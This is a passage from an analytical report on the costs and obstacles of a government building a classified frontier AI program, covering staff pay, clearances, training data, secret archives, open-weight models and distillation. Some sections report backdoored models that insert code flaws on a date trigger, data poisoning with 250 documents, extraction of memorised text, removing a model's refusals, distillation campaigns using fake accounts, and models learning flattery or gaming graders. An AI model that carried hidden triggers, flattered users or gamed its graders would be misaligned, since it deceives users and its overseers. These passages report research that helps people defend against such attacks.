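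The data mixture is another example. Meta disclosed that Llama 3's pre-training data was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. A government could copy these percentages, but it would still have to work out how strictly to filter each category, and it would have no record of the mixtures that Meta tried and rejected.

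Keeping a large cluster working takes practice too. Lockwood wrote that he would love to see a government laboratory use a top-ten supercomputer to train a trillion-parameter model "to convergence", the point where more training brings little improvement, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper. Oak Ridge researchers had done something close to what he was mocking. In 2023 they tested a trillion-parameter model on part of Frontier and published the results, reporting about 32 per cent utilisation, but they did not train the model to completion. The early crashes in the Apertus run support Lockwood's point that a scientific centre has a lot to learn. But the Swiss team eventually succeeded with a much smaller model, which suggests that a team can learn it within one project.

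This knowledge also goes out of date. Commercial labs keep theirs current partly by hiring from one another. A secret program could also hire from the labs, but its staff could not discuss their work with former colleagues, so they would get less help with new problems.

### Pay

Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) adds that $1.1 billion of this was stock. The table converts these figures to annual amounts and compares them with US government limits.

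| Pay or limit | Dollars per person per year |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for most federal salaries, 2026 | 197,200 |
| Salary of the US president | 400,000 |
| Anthropic's average cost without stock | About 450,000 |
| Most that the government repays contractors for one employee, 2025 | About 670,000 |
| Anthropic's average cost with stock | About 1,280,000 |

The Anthropic figures include benefits and payroll taxes, so they overstate employees' salaries. But they are averages for the whole company, and leading researchers earn far more. Kabir mentions one who left Meta a year after it recruited him or her with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. The value of the stock also depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a government salary would look much better if AI share prices collapsed.

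Salaries would be a small part of the program's budget. Paying 500 people $3 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 3 per cent of the estimated price of copying Colossus 2. The obstacle is political, because hundreds of government employees would earn several times the president's salary.

### Would a public staff be cheaper?

Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024) that the government should own data centres, train models and hire many more AI experts. They expect "a more affordable mission-driven staff" to build systems for public purposes and to judge companies' offers more accurately. They argue that agencies now depend on consulting firms that charge high rates for work of varying quality, and that outsourcing has weakened the government's own abilities. The Ash Center at Harvard, where Pascal is a senior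 fellow, also recommends recruiting technical staff to reduce outsourcing.

Lockwood designed systems at a national laboratory's computing centre before joining Microsoft, where he worked on some of its largest AI supercomputers. He called the claim about affordable staff "patently absurd". He argues that the government will keep losing AI staff until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He thinks ambitious people in government now face slow decisions by consensus and colleagues who keep their jobs however little they do. He also asks how the government could justify paying AI staff more than the president.

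The two sides are partly discussing different jobs. Sitaraman and Pascal compare public employees with consultants, and an agency that wants to build a benefits chatbot or check a supplier's claims can probably save money by employing good engineers directly. Lockwood is writing about the people who train frontier models, and the pay figures for them strongly support his argument. But the Vanderbilt paper also proposes that public employees build frontier models for safety research, and his objection fully applies to that proposal.

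Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate the criticism that the government cannot hire fast enough. They answer that a public program would complement the companies rather than replace them, and that the government has led major technical projects before, from the Manhattan Project to the COVID-19 vaccines. They would count it as a benefit if the government had to transform itself to do so again. Lockwood replies that the government led when companies saw no profit in the work, as with the Moon landings, whereas AI already improves profitable products. He also doubts that calling the program a complement would mean much when it and the companies want to hire the same people.

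Lockwood's evidence is mostly his own experience. He says he is not an expert in AI or policy, and he has worked for companies that sell AI infrastructure. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has also weakened one of his arguments. He could not picture a successful company withholding important services from the government over a political difference, and he asked when a major technology firm had ever done so. Anthropic did not cut off the Pentagon, but the dispute made the Vanderbilt paper's worry about dependence more realistic.

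### Clearance, citizenship and secrecy

Most employees of a classified program would need a security clearance. In 2025 the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, so a person hired for two years could spend a third of that time waiting. Foreign relatives, foreign investments and past drug use can lengthen the investigation. To reduce the lost time, the government can prioritize some applicants or grant interim access, and new staff could begin with unclassified work.

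Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States, 38 per cent in China and the rest elsewhere. Up to 63 per cent might therefore be foreign-born, though that figure includes Americans who studied abroad, and some of the foreign-born have since become citizens. The study covers universities as well as companies.

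As a narrow exception to the rule, agencies can give non-citizens with rare skills limited access to some secrets, but not normally to top-secret ones. Governments have taken larger risks with foreign scientists in wartime. A program could also let foreign researchers work on pre-training with public data, without access to secret material, but then many people outside the cleared group would know about the program.

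China would have less trouble with nationality. In the same study, 47 per cent of the top researchers worldwide had taken their first degree in China, and many now work there.

Secrecy makes the job less attractive in other ways. Staff cannot publish, describe their achievements to a future employer or work from home. They leave their phones outside and do much of their work without the internet. The ban on publishing probably deters fewer people than it once did, because the leading labs now keep their best methods secret too. But company researchers can still name a famous product they worked on.

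Some researchers refuse military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's software analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Signing a letter is much easier than turning down a job, and other researchers see defence work as a duty. But a program that needed a large share of a small pool of researchers would struggle if many of them refused.

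### Ways around the rules

The most practical route is one that most national laboratories already use, in which staff work for a contractor, outside civil-service pay scales. Lockwood considers these arrangements a proven model. While he was a contractor, his employer kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget. The law caps the government's reimbursement for each salary at about half of Anthropic's average cost per employee. But an agency can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills it needs, and the contractor can add money of its own. A classified program could therefore pay close to market rates without a new law, although it could not offer shares that might multiply in value.

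Special hiring authorities help less. They let agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, skip the usual competitive hiring process and pay experts more than the normal scale, but most still tie maximum pay to that of senior officials.

Other schemes borrow people for a while:

- The Army's Detachment 201 made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve in June 2025. They included OpenAI's chief product officer and Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer. The expected commitment was about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks.
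- The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Its purpose is to modernise agencies' software and help them use AI.
- The Pentagon can take employees from companies on secondment, usually for three months to two years, while the company goes on paying them.

Part-time officers could advise on a training run but not carry one out, and few Tech Force recruits will have worked on a large one. Secondment from a lab would suit the program better because it solves the pay problem, but the lab would have to give up some of its best people to help build a rival to its own model.

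Lockwood recommends that laboratories plan for constant turnover and use sabbaticals and joint appointments with companies. This could work well for open science, but in a classified program each replacement would need a clearance, and everyone who left would leave knowing secrets.

### Are AI staff joining or leaving?

There are no public figures on how many AI researchers move between companies and government, but the US government lost many technical staff in 2025. The Biden administration had hired more than 200 AI specialists by late 2024. The Trump administration's early cuts affected recent recruits, and the press reported that many of these specialists left. In February 2025, 21 employees of the US Digital Service resigned together, and nearly all the staff of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service left that spring. In total, about 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025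 and 68,000 joined. The Tech Force is partly an attempt to replace the skills lost that year.

The national laboratories had been losing supercomputing experts for longer. When Lockwood moved to Microsoft in 2022, Data Center Dynamics called him the latest in a string of departures from traditional supercomputing. *How has life after leaving the Labs been going?* (Lockwood, 2024) describes a community rethinking its role as companies built ever larger machines. The Genesis Mission's new computers may make the laboratories more attractive, but it is too early to see an effect on staffing.

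Britain offers some evidence on the other side. Its AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has advertised salaries of up to £145,000, far less than the labs pay, so an interesting mission can attract some experts. But the institute tests models rather than building them, and its staff can publish much of their work.

### AI as a substitute for staff

A program short of people could give more of the research to AI. Anthropic already does this on a large scale. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) draws on the company's filing to go public, which values its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay. In April 2026, the monthly value exceeded Anthropic's monthly staff costs, excluding stock compensation, for the first time. Between January and September, it grew more than 250-fold. Anthropic's real cost is lower than these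 prices, and heavy use doesn't prove that the work is worth as much as the staff's. But the growth is fast enough that governments should take it into account when planning a program.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Yet Anthropic has increased its staff fivefold since the end of 2024. So far it has used AI to get more done rather than to manage with fewer people. Models are good at writing code, running experiments and watching for faults, while people still choose most research directions and check the results. A classified program might therefore need fewer engineers than labs did in 2024, but it would still need some people experienced enough to notice when the AI was wrong.

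A classified program would also need the AI models that the labs' researchers use, and research on Anthropic's scale would take far more chips than the agencies' classified networks have had. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones, so the government would have to negotiate an exception or override the terms. Even then, its copy of a model would lack access to the labs' internal code and records of past experiments, which make the same model more useful to the labs' own researchers.

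A program with no access to a frontier model would have to use open-weight models, which are weaker, or early versions of its own. It would then be short of experienced people and lack the AI that could best substitute for them, while the labs used their AI to move further ahead.

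## What training data would a classified program have, and what would it lack?

A classified program could copy or buy most of what commercial labs train on. It would also have secret archives that companies can't normally use, but these would mainly improve specialist work. It would have the most trouble replacing the companies' records of how hundreds of millions of people use their models.

### What the labs train on

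The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages, source code, material from partners, synthetic data from its earlier models, work by experienced professionals, and conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, adds physical texts and employees' use of internal models. Both companies used more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

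That is the top band on the EU's form, and it has no upper limit. Kieran Maynard compared 11 filings and found leading American models in this band, along with Switzerland's Apertus and a model with only 3 billion parameters. Apertus, a publicly funded project, has therefore already collected text on this scale. However, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that none of the summaries it assessed mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

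DeepSeek pre-trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Nvidia used 20 trillion for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), almost half of them from filtered or synthetic web text in the first phase of training. Nvidia also released training data, its training recipe and its reinforcement learning environments. In Nvidia's tests, the model was about as accurate as leading Chinese open-weight models. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, which would fit on four large hard disks that a state could carry into an air-gapped network.

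Choosing the best text takes longer than collecting it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes cutting a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion. For the same number of tokens, the new mixture produced better results than the company's previous one.

Books cost more because someone has to scan them. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know* describes how Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars to buy, cut up and scan used books. The company asked vendors to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. At about 130,000 tokens per book, that is 65 to 260 billion tokens. The Library of Congress has about 26 million catalogued books, or roughly 3.4 trillion tokens. Scanning them all at Anthropic's top speed would take six and a half years, and the government would presumably not want to use a method that requires cutting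 up the books.

Synthetic data requires a model to write it. A government without one could use an open-weight model, as Nvidia did when it used Alibaba's Qwen to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For 1 trillion tokens from Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters:

2 × (2.2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP

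The 248 chips in MITRE's cluster could do this in about three weeks at 10 per cent utilisation.

Labs also pay people to write and grade training material. *Feeding the machine* puts the contractor Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion and that of its rival Scale AI at $870 million. SemiAnalysis puts Scale's revenue for the same year above $1.4 billion.

These contractors now also sell practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, found typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A website replica costs about $20,000, and a replica of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 500,000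 tasks at $2,000 each.

A government could buy tasks from the same vendors. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so it could save money by accepting tasks that other developers also use. Quality control would take more time than purchasing, because models find ways to score well without doing the task, and builders need many attempts to close these loopholes.

| Data | How a state could get it | Rough time |
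|---|---|---|
| Web text and public code | Download it | Weeks, then months of filtering |
| Books | Buy or borrow them and scan them | Six months for up to 2 million |
| Synthetic data | Run an open-weight model | Weeks per trillion tokens on a small cluster |
| Expert work and practice environments | Hire the labs' contractors | One to two years for a large collection |
| Records of mass use | Run a popular service or take a company's records | Years, unless it takes them |

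Even a fast government project would need about two years to build a frontier-scale cluster, so most of this data could be ready before it was fully running.

### What only a state holds

Governments rarely publish the size of their secret archives, but older figures allow some very rough estimates for the United States.

| Archive | Rough volume of text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted communications | 7 trillion tokens a year | NSA figures from 2013, assuming 1 per cent was text |
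| Classified documents and emails | 95 billion tokens a year | 95 million classification decisions in 2012, assuming 1,000 tokens each |
| Finished intelligence reports | 250 million tokens a year | 50,000 reports a year, as the Washington Post found in 2010, assuming 5,000 tokens each |
| Veterans' health records | 400 billion tokens in total | Notes from one university's hospitals, scaled up to 9 million veterans |
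| Tax returns | 260 billion tokens a year | Over 260 million returns and other forms, assuming 1,000 tokens each |

The first row is the least certain. In 2013 the NSA said that the internet carried 1,826 petabytes a day, and that the agency "touched" 1.6 per cent of this and selected 0.025 per cent of that share for review, or about 7.3 terabytes a day. The share that was text is a guess, and internet traffic has grown greatly since then.

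On these estimates, two years of intercepts could contain as much text as a lab uses to pre-train a model. But much of it would be short messages, advertising and duplicates, often without the context needed to understand them. Tax returns repeat the same forms with different numbers. Finished intelligence reports are much better training data because trained analysts write them and explain their reasoning, but 50 years of them at this rate would come to only 12.5 billion tokens.

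Health records are also hard to combine. The Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs historically kept them in different formats and poorly connected databases, according to *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), a Federal Circuit appeals court ruling discussed below.

Most satellite images have no labels. They can help a model learn what landscapes look like, but not which truck carries a missile. In 2017 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, said it would need eight million analysts to examine by hand all the commercial images it expected over the next 20 years. In 2024 the agency announced a labelling program worth about $700 million.

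Nuclear data is even narrower. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in 1992. Simulations have since produced huge files, but these are mostly numbers, such as pressures and temperatures.

### Would secret data improve general ability?

Published results suggest that specialist data mostly improves specialist work. After Nvidia trained a small model on another 100 billion tokens that included legal texts and questions, the model's average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tests, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of the training questions resembled the test questions, so the gain may overstate how much law the model learned. In a separate experiment, Nvidia added synthetic questions on many subjects. The model's score on a hard science test rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while its average in mathematics barely changed.

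Bloomberg's experience closely parallels that of a state with a private archive. In 2023 the company trained a model with 50 billion parameters on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and a similar amount of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tests. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, outperformed it on several of those tests.

Researchers at the AI company Cohere reported in 2024 that adding code to pre-training improved models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 per cent. Programs contain long chains of exact steps, which may be why they help. A state's simulation software contains such chains too, but there isn't enough of it. A hundred million lines, a generous guess, would come to about 1 billion tokens, while Nvidia's latest update of its public code collection contains 173 billion.

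Secret archives could be more valuable as a source of practice tasks. An agency could give a model the evidence analysts had during a past crisis, ask it to predict what would happen next, and grade the prediction against what happened. It would have thousands of such cases that no company could buy. Training on them would probably improve the model's intelligence analysis more than its programming or mathematics.

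### Rules on data about citizens

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records about citizens and permanent residents, and tax law lists who may see a tax return. Intelligence agencies generally have to delete Americans' communications that they have no reason to keep, often within five years. The deletion rule is hard to follow once a model has been trained on those communications, because nobody can reliably remove one person's messages from a model's weights. To be certain they were gone, the agency would have to retrain the model without them.

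The government has planned similar limits on the use of finished models. In May 2026, officials described a contract that would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's products but bar it from using the model on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White House wanted other companies' contracts to follow this one.

A determined government could loosen many of these rules. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials, which led to lawsuits. Chinese security agencies face much weaker legal limits, but their data would also be repetitive and lack labels.

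### Models that contain secrets

Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments, and officials see only those they need for their work. A model trained on several compartments would mix them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, on the dilemma: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." In the same article, Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq specialist who could ask for the real names of agents in Asia.

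A model trained on classified reports could leak their contents, because models memorise some of their training data. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and extracted more than 10,000 passages that it had memorised word for word. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for such text, but users often find ways around refusals. A model could also combine harmless facts from several reports into a conclusion that is itself secret.

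An agency would therefore have to treat the weights as at least as secret as the most sensitive training data. Only people cleared for all of that data could safely use the model without further controls, and the agency would have to review the model's answers before passing them to anyone else. Nuclear weapons data would complicate this further because it has its own law and clearances.

Agencies mostly avoid the problem with retrieval. The documents stay in separate libraries, and the system gives the model only those that the user may read. The model uses them to answer the question and then discards them. By April 2026, 14,000 teams across 27 US government agencies subscribed to Ask Sage, one of the companies that sell such systems. Retrieval gives a model more facts but does not raise its underlying ability. It also works with a commercial model, so access to secrets alone is a weak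 reason for a government to train its own.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a Pentagon plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified information. To limit the risk of exposing secrets, a program could pre-train one model on public data and then make a small secret version for each compartment. But each version would learn from only a fraction of the archive, and someone would first have to sort the documents correctly. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, quotes a Pentagon memo that blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction".

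### Does copyright bind a government?

Copyright applies to the US government, but owners can't get a court order to stop it from training on their work. *28 USC 1498* only lets them sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026) explains that the law also protects government contractors, which would include a lab training a model for the government. Mealey's *Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that in June an appeals court refused to let a computer scientist avoid this law by claiming that the government had taken his property.

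The 4DD case shows how little an owner may recover. 4DD sought more than $5 billion after the government's contractor made thousands of unlicensed copies of 4DD's health-records software. The trial court awarded $12.7 million, based on the price the two sides would probably have negotiated. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved this general method but sent the case back because of errors in applying it. It also ruled that the government need not pay the higher damages that private companies face for deliberate infringement.

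Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works, according to DesignRush. At $750 per work, the usual statutory minimum, the government would owe about $360 million for the same books. It might owe nothing for the training itself. The government argued in a 2026 court filing, described by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, that training on copyrighted text does not normally infringe. The owners might also never learn that a classified program had used their books.

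Some other countries also give public projects considerable freedom. For scientific research, EU law lets research organisations analyse works they can lawfully access, even if the owners object. Apertus's training data still excluded websites whose owners had objected.

### Feedback from mass use

Companies learn from their users what people want, which answers they reject and where a model fails in everyday use. Google trains on chats from its Gemini app, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Anthropic used to train on users' conversations only if they agreed. It now does so unless they refuse, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). The change risked annoying customers, which suggests that Anthropic values the data.

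The closest US government equivalent is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial models in unclassified work. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), while ChatGPT has roughly 600 times as many. Military staff could also do less with it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect it to their email. The platform therefore captures few of the long, complicated tasks that labs most want to learn from.

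Some of the clearest public evidence that feedback helps comes from Cursor, whose software suggests code as programmers type. In September 2025 Cursor described retraining its model on whether users accepted or ignored its suggestions. It handled over 400 million suggestions a day. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

Feedback on conversations is less reliable. As *Feeding the machine* explains, models trained on people's preferences can learn tricks such as flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much, and partly blamed the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

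DeepSeek's record suggests that a developer can get close to the frontier with little feedback from its own users. Its V3 model was already competitive before its app became popular in January 2025. For V4, DeepSeek (2026) reports that its own researchers produced the question-and-answer data, with only "a small portion potentially based on user input". DeepSeek may still have benefited indirectly from other companies' users by following those companies' methods and models.

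Paid testers could replace some of the user data a classified program would lack. For its InstructGPT model in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A state could easily hire 10,000 testers. But many of the questions for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, and testers inventing their own would miss much of what real users ask. If 10,000 testers each had 20 conversations a day, they would produce 200,000 conversations daily, while ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025.

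No lab has published a comparison of frontier models trained with and without user data, so how much a classified program would lose by lacking it is unknown. The loss would be small for a program that mainly wanted to find software flaws, because a computer can check whether an attack works, and much larger for one that wanted a model as broadly useful as the commercial ones.

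## How far could a government get by starting from someone else's model?

A government could avoid most of the cost of a frontier model by starting from one that a company has already trained. With an open-weight model and a few million dollars of further training, it would probably be six to ten months behind the best models on sale. It could close that gap for only a few months by taking a company's latest weights. To go on making frontier models, it would have to take over a working lab and keep its staff.

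### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared its score on an index of test results with those of publicly available closed models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

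Government testers have reported longer lags. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. GLM-5.2 scored 75 to GPT-5.5's 81 on a public programming test, but 42 to 78 on a private test that CAISI wrote. Amazon (2026) found the same pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 78 to 71 on a widely used programming test but lost by 59 to 85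 on tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Three months is therefore probably too low an estimate for difficult work. All these figures also leave out any stronger models that the labs have not released.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, the area that matters most to intelligence agencies.

Even these lags are far shorter than compute alone would predict. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Grok 4 used 86 times as much, which implies a lag of about 33 months by the formula in the first section. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 had passed that level less than six months earlier. The index has wide margins of error, and the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Still, followers need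 much less compute than the leaders did, because methods improve and followers can learn from the leaders' models. A state program that copied well could therefore be closer to the frontier than one would expect from its hardware.

### Who makes them, and what further training adds

Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), more than 20 of them were better than the best Western one until October 2026. That month Meta released Muse Spark Open, and the American start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Amazon's Ergo followed in December. Nvidia's openly documented Nemotron models would suit a government that wanted to learn how to pre-train a model as well as use one.

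Developers' updates to their own models give some idea of what further training adds. Z.ai raised GLM-5's score on Epoch AI's index by 3.3 points in eight weeks, and Moonshot raised Kimi K2.5's by 3.4 points in twelve. Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months of frontier progress, so each update equaled about seven weeks. These gains are smaller than the index's margin of error, and the companies may have changed more than the later stages of training. An outside team that had never seen the original data would probably gain less in general ability, but it could gain a great deal in a narrow field, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with crystal structures.

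Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Suppose a government trained it on another 2 trillion tokens, as the Swiss team did with Apertus:

6 × (4.2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

The table compares this with training a model of the same design from scratch on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V4, and with repeating Grok 4's training run. The table assumes 16-bit precision, 25 per cent utilisation and the chip-rental prices used earlier.

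| Job | FLOP | Computing cost | Time on all of Lux | Time on MITRE's 248 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting Muse Spark Open | 5 × 10^23 | $0.8–1.7 million | 2 days | 3 months |
| Training the same design from nothing | 7.6 × 10^24 | $13–25 million | 5 weeks | 4 years |
| Repeating Grok 4's run | 5 × 10^26 | $0.8–1.7 billion | 6 years | 260 years |

Adapting the model takes a fifteenth of the compute needed to train the same design from scratch, and a thousandth of what was used to train Grok 4. Experiments and reinforcement learning could multiply the compute several times, but the project would still be within a single agency's means. For a small cluster, memory might be a tighter limit than speed. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 13 terabytes for the whole model, and MITRE's chips have about 20 terabytes combined.

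### The risks of a rival's weights

A government can run a foreign model without sending any data abroad. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, with no connection to Z.ai's service. The danger is that the weights may encode hidden behaviour, which nobody can yet rule out by inspecting them.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government that adapted a rival's model could therefore leave a similar trigger in place without knowing it. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted one.

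Training from scratch reduces this risk but does not remove it. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger that made a model produce gibberish. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But a government that assembles its own data can at least search it for such documents.

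The publisher also decides what the model can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data from training before it released the model's weights. An agency that wanted to use such a model for cyber operations could run it and train away its refusals, but would also have to teach it the hacking skills it never learned.

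Companies may also stop publishing their models. Meta keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed, and Alibaba offers some of its best Qwen models only as a service. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A government can keep any model it has already downloaded. But Mozilla also found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full account of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. A government left with an old model could keep adapting it but would have no instructions for building its successor.

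### Distillation

In its original form, distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible next token. For each position in a text, training reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ *p* × log *q*

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher ends up choosing, because they also show which alternatives it considered plausible.

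Commercial services usually return only finished text, so developers who distil a closed model send it a large number of prompts, discard answers that fail automatic checks, and train their own model, the student, on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so 10 billion tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost only $200,000. But 10 billion tokens is a two-thousandth of a 20-trillion-token pre-training dataset, so the student has to be a capable model already.

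Distillation from such a model transfers reasoning very well. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with its much larger R1 model. The distilled model solved 73 per cent of the problems in a US mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Qwen model extensive reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent.

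Broad knowledge transfers less well. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks the training examples did not cover.

A model trained on another model's answers also can't learn from answers that the other model refuses to give. In a joint test of hacking ability, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. The testers had switched off such filters on the American models.

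GLM-5.2 does not fit that explanation. US agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber and about six overall. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills.

### The accusations of September 2026

The White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar complaints about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of companies named.

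The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024. Moonshot allegedly took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The advisory describes fake accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts that asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Labs normally hide that reasoning because it is valuable training data.

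The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training a model left out the cost of data obtained this way. But they were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Distillation could be the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, or only one of several.

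The second view fits the public evidence better. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all pre-train large models on trillions of tokens, and distillation could not have replaced that work. It could have saved them much of the expensive experimentation and human labour in post-training. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own improvements, so the number of months it saves is unknown.

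A government would get the same benefit only if it had a strong base model and a way to query a better one. A program on an air-gapped network would have to collect the answers outside and carry them in. If it collected them without permission, the answers might be bad, because the US advisory recommends that companies subtly alter what they send to suspected distillers without telling them. The American government could avoid this by paying a lab for the answers, but it would still need the lab to keep producing better models.

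### Taking over a company

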